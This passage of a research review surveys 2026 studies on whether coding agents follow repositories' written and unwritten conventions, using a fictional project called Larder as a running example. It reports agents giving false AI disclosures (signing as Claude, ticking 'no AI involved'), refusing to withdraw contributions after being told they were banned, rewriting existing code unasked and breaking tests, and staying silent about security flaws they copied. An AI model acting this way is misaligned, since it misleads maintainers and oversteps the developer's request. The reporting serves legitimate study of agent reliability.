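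The researchers also report that the average successful run broke 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied, or 34.1%. This is lower than the headline figure of 43.1% mainly because the 22.6 includes rules on which the program reached no verdict, for example because it would have needed the results of a full test run. These make up about 17% of the rules that applied, and the headline figure leaves them out. Doing the same for the per-run figure raises it to about 41%, and the remaining two points probably come from differences in which runs each figure covers.

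The score can also favor agents that do less. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no pull request text triggers six rules and passes them all, while a fuller submission triggers 24 and fails one, so it scores lower. Because all the tasks are bug fixes, 304 of the 823 rules did not apply in any run. Many of those rules concern larger jobs, such as retiring an old feature.

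### Rules stated in the request

A developer can avoid the lookup problem by putting the rules in the request. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works on 358 tasks from 23 repositories in eight groups of programming languages. A language model wrote 2,836 requirements, about eight per task, modeled on what developers ask of coding agents. An agent might have to stay within one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and list the commands it ran.

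Programs checked the simpler requirements and a language model judged the rest. On a sample of 480 items, the model's judgments matched those of the majority of five engineers 89.4% of the time. Where they differed, the model was often more lenient, for instance when an agent had met only part of a requirement.

Of the 19 combinations of model and harness tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness did best, meeting 70.1% of the individual requirements, and GPT-5.4-Mini, also in Cline, did worst, at 32.4%. Adding the requirements barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, perhaps partly because agents can complete a task while ignoring the requirements.

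Claude Opus 4.8 met every item in only 19.0% of tasks, partly because each task has about ten items, including those about the order or priority of requirements. An agent with an independent 69% chance of meeting each item would meet all of them in only 2% or 3% of tasks. The actual result is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. A perfect score may also be impossible on some tasks. The five engineers judged about 6% of a sample of requirements to be unworkable, either because no agent could meet them or because they would block the task. If unworkable requirements are spread evenly, around four tasks in ten contain at least one.

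Agents had the most trouble when one step had to come before another. They complied 46.7% of the time in those cases, compared with 58.1% when two requirements only had to both be met. The true figure for ordering may be lower, because the judging model sometimes accepted steps in the wrong order as long as both had happened.

The harness also made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4-Mini met 58.5% of all items in OpenCode and only 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did 10.5 points better in Cline. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so smaller gaps between harnesses could be due to chance, but GPT-5.4-Mini's gap of nearly 28 points almost certainly isn't.

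The paper also used a language model to label the cause of each failure. The model attributed 38.2% of failures to the agent not noticing the requirement and 21.9% to the agent prioritizing something else. These labels are guesses from the written record, but they fit the SWE-CC result that having a rule in context is often not enough to make an agent follow it.

### Code rules and process rules

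SWE-CC gives the clearest comparison between kinds of rule, because it shows how compliance with each kind changes when agents have the rule's text. Each range in the table covers the two harnesses' averages across the four models.

| Kind of rule | Followed with only a link to the guidelines | Followed with the rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84% | 85–86% |
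| Tests | 67–71% | 71–75% |
| Documentation in the code | 62–63% | 61–63% |
| Commits | 60–63% | 87–90% |
| Pull requests and release notes | 36–40% | 52–59% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 15–21% | 27–31% |

Including the style rules in the file barely changed how often agents followed them. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, since models already write code in the usual style of the language and most projects ask for that style. A team can probably leave such rules out of its instructions with little effect, at least if its style is common.

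Commit rules gained the most, nearly 27 points in both harnesses. They are often arbitrary, so an agent that hasn't read them has to guess. Once it knows them, they are easy to apply because they only come up when it writes the commit. Putting these rules in the context window is therefore most of what it takes to get an agent to follow them.

Larder's changelog rule would belong in SWE-CC's group of rules on pull requests and release notes. That group includes a similar rule from the astronomy library Astropy, which requires a changelog entry with each change. Agents missed more than 40% of the rules in this group even when the text was available to them. These rules may be harder to follow than a commit format because the agent has to remember an extra task after the bug is fixed and the tests pass.

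The bottom row, which covers the 37 rules about AI-assisted contributions, understates how well agents follow the rules they can satisfy. Eighteen of the 823 rules require something only a person can do, such as certifying that they have read and understood the change, and most of those eighteen are in this row. The highest score an agent working alone could get here is therefore well below 100%.

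The other two studies give a broadly similar order. In real commits, Voria and colleagues found average compliance rates of 63.6% for implementation details (which include code style), 49.2% for testing and 34.0% for the development process. Only the gap between the first two held up at every level of evidence, because only 50 instructions concerned process. When the rules were in the request, Zhu and colleagues found rates of 65.7% for code style, 56.6% for testing, 50.1% for workflow and 41.0% for reporting. The three studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the order is more reliable than any single rate.

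The main gap in this evidence is architecture. Only 40 of the instructions that Voria and colleagues evaluated concerned it. Agents followed those 38.2% of the time on average, but 40 instructions are too few to say whether a rule like Larder's storage rule is harder to follow than one about naming.

Agents in ANCHOR did relatively well on limits and prohibitions. They met 66.6% of the requirements about what they could change and 72.4% of those about dependencies, although only 49 requirements concerned dependencies. Han and colleagues found the same with skills. An agent often satisfies a prohibition by doing nothing unusual, whereas a required step takes extra work.

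### When the rule is about AI itself

Some projects ban AI-generated contributions or set conditions for them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow four kinds of these rules, using 106 bug reports from 49 repositories. For each bug report, the agent received the report and a copy of the project, including its rules, and had to prepare commits and a pull request. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

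When the harness had not already loaded the rule, the agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). That rate is even lower than in SWE-CC, where the prompt mentioned the guidelines.

The researchers then added the exact rule to AGENTS.md. Separately, they let the agent finish without help and, if it had broken the rule, told it which rule it broke and asked it to fix the work. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four agents. The last column includes runs that needed no correction.

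| Rule | No help | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Do not submit AI-generated work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a certain step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

The first row, on whether agents check their work before declaring it finished, matters most to ordinary teams. This is the most common specific subject of rules in instruction files, and Zarzycki found such rules in 49.7% of repositories. Whether an agent runs the checks seems to depend mainly on the model. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 ran them in 92% of unaided runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%.

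Yang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reminders and quotations restore verification as well as corrections do. Quoting the rule left Claude Sonnet 4.6's verification rate at 42% and raised GPT-5.3-Codex's only from 4% to 8%. A correction after the fact brought GPT-5.3-Codex to 100%, so it was evidently able to run the checks all along.

Quoting the rule helped more with disclosure, which rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, which the researchers counted as a violation. A program that only checked whether a disclosure was present would have passed these cases. The harness has access to the model's name, so it could fill it in automatically. In other runs, agents ticked a box in the pull request form stating that no AI was involved.

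Without help, no agent declined to contribute, and most didn't withdraw their work even when told that the project bans AI contributions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Yang and colleagues think agents generally add to finished work readily but resist undoing it, and suggest that training never rewards agents for stopping.

When a project bans a contribution, an agent could reasonably prepare the fix anyway and warn the user that the project won't accept it. The user had asked for the fix, and Kearns reports that the official AGENTS.md guidance lets a user's explicit request override the file. The benchmark counts preparing the fix as a violation because it uses the prepared pull request as a stand-in for a submission. But the agents weren't giving such warnings in the runs the researchers describe, and the objection doesn't apply once the agent has been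 told to withdraw.

Rules that reserve a step for a person, such as "ask before changing the database schema", are closer to what a private team might need. The evidence on these rules is thin because each agent had only 9 or 10 usable runs, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 34%.

### Would stronger models do better?

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. SWE-CC mostly used lighter, cheaper models. ANCHOR tested models ranging from small ones such as GPT-5.4-Mini to Claude Opus 4.8, and the study of AI contribution rules used models from roughly the same period.

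In ANCHOR, the combinations that completed more tasks also met more requirements, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Better models should therefore follow more of a team's rules on average. The bans on AI contributions are an exception, since GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in that comparison but the least likely to withdraw its work.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one simple rule to real instruction files, asking for a short comment in every Python function the agent wrote or changed. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, included the comment in every such function in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on how the rule was worded.

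## Can agents pick up unwritten conventions from the code?

Agents closely copy the code around them, and they pick up many unwritten conventions this way. In one controlled experiment, they abandoned their usual way of writing something in 359 of 360 runs because the existing code did it differently. But they copy security flaws too, and they often miss conventions that have no example in the code they are editing, such as adding a changelog entry.

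### Code as a set of examples

The code an agent opens works much like the examples that Brown and colleagues put in GPT-3's prompts. The agent can't use other code as an example unless the model saw it in training.

Long before coding agents existed, *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) introduced Naturalize, a tool for learning a project's conventions from its code. The paper distinguished laws, which a team states and enforces, from mores, the common practice that nobody has written down. About a third of the code reviews the researchers examined contained comments on conventions. Naturalize built a statistical model of a project's code, flagged names and formatting that were improbable under that model, and suggested alternatives from similar places in the code. It suggested nothing where the code had no consistent practice. Its top suggestions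 for names were 94% accurate, and five open-source projects accepted 14 of the 18 patches the researchers generated with it. Naturalize learned from the entire codebase, because a convention only becomes visible across many separate decisions. A coding agent usually has to infer the convention from the few files it has opened.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the ANCHOR team) tested how agents use such examples in *Precedent or Intent?*. They built a small Python web service with six endpoints, functions that each answer one kind of request. Three endpoints handled tasks and three handled projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add another endpoint for tasks. The researchers studied six choices that the instructions left open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or text, and their hidden tests accepted either option.

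With no endpoints to copy, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol all preferred the same options and chose them in 359 of 360 runs. When all six endpoints used the opposite option, the agents followed the existing code, also in 359 of 360 runs. The prompt included an instruction to follow the code's conventions but didn't specify them. The result shows that agents can infer a convention when asked to look for one, but it is weaker evidence of what they do without that instruction.

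### Which files agents copy

The researchers then made the existing code inconsistent. For each choice, they called one option the alternative and used it in one, two or three files of one group. The other group kept the opposite option. The table shows how often the new endpoint used the alternative.

| Files using the alternative | When they were task files | When they were project files |
|---|---|---|
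| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

Agents almost always followed the task files, even when they had also read the project files. In 45 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose an ID format when some project files used a different format from the task files. It had those project files in its context in all 45 runs and discussed the mismatch in 22, but it followed the task files every time. This is often sensible, since the most closely related code is usually the best guide. But it means that agents can fail to apply a codebase's common convention when they work in a part of the code that does things differently.

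The agent's choice of convention sometimes depended more on which file contained the example than on how many files did. In one test of naming style, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the alternative style in 11 of 15 runs when only the file for listing tasks used it, and in none when the files for creating and updating tasks both used it. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be because the new endpoint retrieved a task, which is more like listing tasks than creating or updating them.

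Agents also favored nearby code in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They handled errors the way the neighboring code did in all 945 runs that could be classified. They were less consistent about whether to wrap a response in an outer object, following the local pattern in a reported 85% of the runs that tested this. In about half of the runs that tested this, however, the local pattern was also the agents' own preference. When the local pattern went against that preference, agents followed it in 148 of 210 runs (70%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed it in the Go project.

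For Larder, this suggests that an agent adding a page in `web/` will probably use the storage layer if the neighboring pages do, even if the rule isn't written down. In a new folder, the agent has no nearby code to copy, so it is more likely to follow patterns it learned in training.

### Copying bad patterns

An agent that copies nearby code also copies its faults. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

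The more realistic experiment used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code where the project had once had a memory bug. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of runs when the similar code had the check, but in only 42% when it lacked it. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points across all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem persists in stronger models.

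These tasks probably overstate the usual effect, because the researchers chose places with a close match elsewhere in the project, and only 253 of 804 candidates had one. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to finished applications that they didn't need for the task. Compared with having no finished applications nearby, having insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and having secure ones raised it by 4.4.

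Telling an agent to match the existing style is an obvious way to get it to follow unwritten conventions. In the C and C++ tasks, that instruction widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning agents not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap. But in the web tasks, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighboring code than agents told to match the style. The warning seems to make agents copy less in general, without helping them choose what to copy.

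When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the models found the flaw in 70% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in 77% of cases. They rarely mentioned the flaw unasked; Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 12% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A separate review after the work is finished could therefore catch many copied flaws.

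The same probably applies to harmless conventions. If a developer asks for a second import script and no written rule forbids `print` calls, an agent that uses Larder's old script as a model is likely to fill the new one with them. An agent writing a third script would then have two bad examples to follow.

### What agents do and don't pick up

He and colleagues, whose definition of a norm appears earlier, measured how many of a project's norms agents meet without help. Their benchmark, RepoNormBench, has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. Each task is to add one new feature. They used language models to help compile 160 norms from the projects' documents, settings, code and tests, so some norms are written down and others are visible only in the code. Eight or nine norms apply to the average task.

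The norms fall into two groups. Behavioral norms concern how the software runs, what it depends on and whether other programs can still use it. Contribution norms concern what should accompany a change (tests, documentation, changelog entries and notes in the code about what changed) and how the code should look (style and type annotations, which label the kind of data a function handles).

Their main measure is the norm compliance rate (NCR). If an agent meets *P* of a task's norms and breaks *F*, its score for that task is *P* / (*P* + *F*). This leaves out norms that don't apply and norms for which the automatic checks give no verdict. The NCR is the average score over all tasks with at least one verdict, so a task with three norms counts as much as one with twelve.

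Suppose a developer asks an agent to let users filter Larder's page of expiring stock by supplier, and seven norms apply:

| Norm | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old links to the page still work | Behavioral | Met |
| The change adds no outside packages | Behavioral | Met |
| An empty result shows a message, not an error | Behavioral | Met |
| The change includes tests | Contribution | Met |
| The changelog has a new entry | Contribution | Broken |
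| The user guide mentions the filter | Contribution | Broken |
| New functions have type annotations | Contribution | No verdict |

The score for this task is 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%. It is 3 / 3, or 100%, for the behavioral norms and 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, for the contribution norms.

The real results look similar. The researchers ran three inexpensive models in mini-SWE-agent, first without extra guidance and then with norms from RepoNorm, their tool for finding them in a project. Each cell below gives the result without the norms, then with them.

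| Model | Behavioral NCR | Contribution NCR | Tasks passing all tests | Tasks passing all tests and norm checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.5% → 96.0% | 33.8% → 49.2% | 59.5% → 68.6% | 4 → 10 of 121 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 94.8% → 93.8% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 3 → 6 of 121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.6% → 90.3% | 25.3% → 33.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 1 → 2 of 121 |

Without guidance, agents met 88% to 96% of the behavioral norms but only 25% to 34% of the contribution norms. One likely reason is that meeting a behavioral norm is often part of making the feature work, and the agent has to read the relevant code anyway. The evidence for a contribution norm is often in a file the agent doesn't need to open. In the Jinja task described earlier, an agent can write the feature without looking at the contribution guide or the changelog, which had a section ready for unreleased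 changes. This can't be the full explanation, because contribution norms also include style and type annotations, which are visible in the code.

The earlier Tiktoken example shows that an agent can also miss a behavioral norm when it can see the relevant code. The task required the agent to keep the existing repair of malformed text for text that wasn't split into chunks, and it did. But it left the repair out of its new code for chunks, which called the same encoder, the component that turns text into tokens. The agent didn't infer the general rule that any text going to that encoder may need repair.

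Supplying the norms helped most with contributions. The paper reports that contribution NCR rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, a relative gain of 32% to 45%, but agents still broke more than half of these norms on average. When the researchers instead gave agents a generated guide to the project's structure and behavior, overall NCR changed by less than two points in either direction. Agents seem to need a statement of what a contributor must do, which a description of the code doesn't necessarily provide.

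Even with the package, agents passed both the tests and every norm check on very few tasks. With eight or nine norms per task, forgetting one changelog entry is enough to fail. The increases in both kinds of task success are too small to be statistically reliable, and agents used about a third more tokens with the package.

### How RepoNorm infers a norm

RepoNorm collects written rules from documents and settings, and infers unwritten ones by looking for a pattern and then searching for code that contradicts it. Agents usually don't have time for this work in the middle of a task. He et al. illustrate the search for unwritten rules with Jinja's filters, functions that transform a value in a page template.

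A language model first describes what individual functions do. The `first` filter returns the first item in a list, and the `random` filter returns a random item. Their code differs, but the model describes both as returning a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. From these two cases, it proposes the norm that any filter reducing a list to a single value should return the undefined value when the list is empty.

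RepoNorm then tests this proposal on the other functions in the file, recording whether each one supports it, contradicts it, falls outside it or is unclear. `last`, `min` and `max` support it. But `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list, and `join`, which combines items into one piece of text, returns an empty string. `min` and `max` share a helper function, so RepoNorm doesn't count them as independent evidence.

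The counterexamples show that the proposed norm is too broad. RepoNorm is allowed to narrow it only once at this stage, so it limits the norm to filters that select an item from the list, then checks it again. This excludes `sum` and `join`, and the other five filters all support the narrower norm.

The narrowed norm then goes through a final check, which can also use the project's history. Jinja's developers once moved a second version of `first` into the same file and kept the undefined value, which suggests that the behavior was deliberate. The current code must also support a norm for it to be accepted. RepoNorm accepts the norm, rejects it or sets it aside for review. It files accepted norms under the parts of the project they cover.

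An agent that had read only `first` or only `sum` could easily have learned the wrong rule for a new filter. Comparing filters across the file shows the difference between the two cases.

The researchers estimate that 86% of the accepted entries are correct in every detail, based on GPT-6 Astra's judgments of a sample of 300. Two people rechecked some of the entries, and where the two agreed, their judgment matched the model's about 90% of the time. An average package has about 142 entries, so around 20 would contain some error. A wrong norm could do more harm than a missing one if the agent relies on it.

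The packages also missed most of the benchmark's 160 norms. They fully covered 35 (22%) and at least partly covered 63 (39%). When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 53%, but precision fell to 75%. The coding agents never used these larger packages, so it is unclear whether the extra coverage would outweigh the extra errors.

### Rules that come out in code review

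Some conventions become visible only when a reviewer objects to a change. The finished code shows what the team chose, but often not what it rejected or why.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case from Django in which a developer fixed duplicate database results by calling `distinct()`. The fix passed the tests, but the team later removed it because it failed with one type of database. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When the researchers gave the original problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests.

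The SWE-Shield benchmark links 495 programming tasks from six projects to 1,787 design constraints from code reviews. To find the constraints, a language model read review discussions six comments at a time and extracted the suggestions. It then compared the code before and after each review to see whether the developer had adopted them, and merged suggestions that addressed the same problem. People checked which constraints were relevant to each task. The benchmark leaves out simple style rules, so it mostly covers matters such as error handling and the reuse of existing functions.

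The agents, which ran models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every applicable constraint in 33% to 50% of tasks. These figures somewhat understate their performance, because they count tasks where no constraint applied to the agent's solution as not satisfied. Without those tasks, the range is 43% to 57%. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to meeting the constraints, with no agent scoring above 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

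Some of these constraints come from reviews of the change that originally solved the task, so agents could only infer them from the code. But even after Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints and asked them to revise their work, 31% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions still broke at least one, down from 37%. Some of the remaining violations may be judging errors, since the three language models that judged compliance agreed with human experts on only 81% of a sample.

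He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RepoNorm, avoided that problem in *SWE-Gate* by checking constraints with tests. They took requirements from real code reviews and built 303 repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. In one task, the agent has to make a program raise an error for an unsupported data type, with the added constraint that the error message must name the type. Each task has one sample solution that fixes the bug but breaks the constraint, and another that fixes the bug and meets the constraint.

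GPT-5.5 met the constraint in 54.6% of its working repairs when the prompt left it out, and in 70.5% when the prompt included it. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved by 10 to 14 points, but they also fixed fewer bugs. Across all four models, 221 of 644 working repairs broke a constraint that the agent had been given.

The 54.6% doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 infers a project's conventions. The researchers took each requirement from one project's reviews and built the task in another, so the second project's code may contain no example of the requirement. Many of the requirements are also good practice in any project, so a model could meet them from its training alone.

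Agents had particular trouble with constraints that required them to extend a fix beyond the immediate failure, even when the prompt stated those constraints. In their working repairs, the three stronger models met 46% to 63% of these constraints, compared with 74% to 82% of the constraints about telling a missing value from an empty one. The Tiktoken agent failed similarly when it kept the repair in one place but didn't extend it to another.

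### Does tidy code lead to tidy additions?

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) has the design best suited to answering this question, but it didn't measure whether agents pick up unwritten conventions. It compared tidier and messier versions of six codebases. Agents had created the second version of each by either adding clutter to a clean project or cleaning up a messy one, without changing its behavior. Trivedi and Schmitt measured tidiness with SonarQube, a program made by their employer that flags questionable code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 runs.

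Tidiness made no real difference to the agent's success rate. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the tidier code and 92.1% in the messier code. In the tidier code, it used 7% fewer input tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. But the token savings varied by task. Excluding six control tasks designed to be unaffected by tidiness, the agent used fewer input tokens in the tidier version on 16 tasks and more on 11.

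Trivedi and Schmitt didn't run SonarQube on the agent's code, so their results can't show whether the agent wrote tidier code in tidier projects.

The security experiments offer some indirect evidence. When Sun and colleagues had an agent write a new web application alongside code whose flaws couldn't occur in it, the application's security changed little and in no consistent direction, even when they told the agent to follow the existing style. Agents seem to copy specific patterns that fit the task more than they adopt a general standard of care. If that holds for tidiness, replacing the `print` calls in Larder's import script should help when an agent next writes an importer, but make little difference when it writes a new page in `web/`.

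## What do agents do when the instruction file and the code disagree?

Agents usually follow the instruction file when it conflicts with the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested such conflicts in 40 small projects, and agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Adding one sentence made them follow the code instead. Neither choice is always right, because the file may be out of date or the code may not yet follow it.

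### How the two come apart

Often the file is out of date because the code has changed. Xu and Wu give an example from Supabase, a company that makes a database platform. After its developers moved their dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, a skill in the repository still described the dashboard as a version 18 project for 13 days and instructed agents to skip the newer patterns. In a case like this, the agent should follow the code.

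The instruction file can also be ahead of the code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, describe a team that banned imports from MUI, a library of interface components, in its instruction file and explained there that it was removing the library. The code still had 132 of these imports on the day the team wrote the rule. The agent should follow the file in this case, because every new import makes the migration longer.

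Both cases can look the same to the agent, which has a rule in its context and code that contradicts the rule. That project's explanation is unusual, since most files that Ghimire and Damian studied don't mark such rules as goals.

### How often instruction files are wrong

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories for outdated references, such as the names of functions, scripts and files that no longer exist. They used an existing checker built for READMEs (a project's introductory document for people). A reference counted as outdated if the code contained the name when the team first committed the instruction file but no longer does. The checker flagged at least one reference in 23.0% of the repositories, but only 230 of the 18,048 references overall (1.27%). The median affected repository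 had one.

One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and judged 32 to be real problems. At that rate, about 0.8% of all references were outdated. The method also misses references that a team added in later edits, so Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible rather than as a precise estimate.

Ghimire and Damian found few errors in paths too. They checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects and estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs. More than half of the wrong paths had never been right. When a code change made a correct path outdated, teams fixed or removed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. The outdated paths that remained had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

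Rules about architecture were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian used a program to check 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others, and reviewed the reported violations by hand. The code already violated 33 of the rules (18%) on the day the team wrote them. The true share is probably higher, because the program had missed violations of 5 out of 40 rules that seemed to hold. For 26 of the 33 rules, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. The program found only four rules that the code followed at first and violated later.

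So when an architectural rule and the code disagree, the rule usually describes what the team is aiming for, and the agent should follow the file. That may be less true of older projects, since the researchers observed the median file for only 67 days. Neither study covers conventions such as Larder's logger rule, and it is unknown how often those go out of date. But *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that most AI configuration files never change after the first commit, so they can't reflect later changes to the code. Xu and Wu quote its figure as 73.8% across 441 company repositories. The share in Ghimire and Damian's open-source projects was 38%.

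Ghimire and Damian also looked for new violations in 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by one of the rules. They confirmed 5 among the 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent and 9 among the other 5,752. The rate is 1.8 times as high for agents, but 14 violations are too few to show a real difference.

### The experiment with outdated files

Each of Xu and Wu's projects had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The request described only what the feature should do. To build it, an agent had to choose four or five times between two conventions, such as `print` or a logger. The existing code consistently used one convention and the file required the other. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions. For example, the file required `print` in some projects and a logger in others. A model's own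 preference therefore couldn't explain the overall result.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each worked on every project twice with an added sentence that gave the existing code precedence and twice without it, for 320 runs in total.

| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
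| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices matched the file, about 30 matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Both agents mostly followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. In the other two, how to handle money and configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

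Claude Code nearly always mentioned the conflict in its final reply, and in one case it said that the existing modules went against CLAUDE.md. Reporting the conflict is a reasonable way to handle an explicit instruction that might be wrong, provided someone reads the reply. Codex CLI usually followed the instruction file without comment. In 20 runs, a quarter of its total, it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one, Codex CLI had replaced a set of named values with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import the names they needed.

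*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment that found an even stronger preference for written rules. When existing code contradicted a written standard, agents followed the standard on every point of conflict in all 39 trials. They did so even when it required worse code, such as using floating-point numbers to divide money, which can introduce rounding errors.

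Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how a bad standard affects the code agents write. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when a correct standard agreed with the code, in 33% when they had only the code, and in 0% when the standard required the worse form. They conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place.

The 33% is far below the near-perfect copying that Zhu and colleagues saw, perhaps because their prompt told agents to follow the code's conventions. A team that deletes an outdated rule may therefore also need to ask agents to match the existing code.

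### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how each text reaches the model. The harness inserts the instruction file in a user message, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize user instructions over text returned by tools, so that commands in a web page or file can't hijack an agent. The same training gives an outdated line in CLAUDE.md priority over the code. Claude Code also adds a statement that the file's instructions override default behavior, but Codex CLI, which adds no such statement, followed the file even more often.

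This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The added sentence would probably have changed the agents' choices under almost any explanation, because it specified exactly what to do in a conflict. Mohammadi and colleagues' standard also complicates the account, because it was in an ordinary workspace file, STYLE.md, and so presumably reached the model as tool output, just like the code. The tasks did include an instruction to read the file, which may have given its text the standing of an instruction too. Another possibility is that a written rule is clearer than code. "Use the logger" states a requirement, whereas forty files that use the logger don't show whether the team would accept an exception.

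### What the added sentence does

One sentence in a developer's personal instruction file, which applies to every project on her computer, tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. Adding this sentence raised the share of choices that matched the existing code from 4.2% to 91.4% across the two agents and ended Codex CLI's rewrites.

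Asking the agent to list inconsistencies is useful in any project because it gives the team a chance to correct the file. The precedence rule is useful only if the file is the outdated source, and Xu and Wu set up all 40 projects that way. They didn't test a team in the middle of a migration.

Xu and Wu's results still suggest what would happen when a team first writes a new pattern into the instruction file. All the existing code would use the old pattern, so an agent would face the same conflict as in their projects, where the file required one convention and the code consistently used another. The sentence would therefore probably make the agent continue the old pattern about nine times in ten.

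### Larder halfway through a migration

Suppose Larder's pages used to query the database directly, and the team is now moving those queries into the storage layer. The root CLAUDE.md already contains the rule "Only the storage layer may query the database." The table shows what an agent would probably do when it adds a page, going by the experiments above.

| Stage | Existing pages | Right choice | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
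|---|---|---|---|---|
| The migration begins | All query the database directly | Storage layer | Storage layer | Direct query |
| The migration is half finished | Three of six use the storage layer | Storage layer | Storage layer | Depends on which pages it copies |
| The migration is complete | All use the storage layer | Storage layer | Storage layer | Storage layer |
| The team later switches to a new `queries/` folder but forgets the file | All use `queries/` | `queries/` | Storage layer | `queries/` |

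The agent without the sentence is wrong only in the last row, while the agent with it gets that row right but is wrong in the first and unreliable in the second.

Suppose the change is half finished, and a developer with the sentence in her personal file asks for the page of expiring stock. The code now contains both patterns, so "existing code" could mean either. Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy the most closely related files, so the agent will probably follow the page that lists all stock. If the team has already converted that page, the new one will use the storage layer. If not, the new page will probably query the database directly, even though half of `web/` no longer does.

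Larder's tests won't reveal the problem, because both versions show the right stock. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a benchmark of migrations across entire repositories, a correct migration and an untouched repository can likewise both get a perfect test score, so the benchmark includes a separate audit of whether the new technology has replaced the old.

Without the sentence, the agent will probably use the storage layer, but it might also convert the three remaining pages, as Codex CLI did with existing code in a quarter of its runs. That would move the migration forward, but the developer asked for one page and would have to review changes to four, possibly with broken tests.

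A more precise rule should help with both problems. Ghimire and Damian advise teams to state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Larder's team could write:

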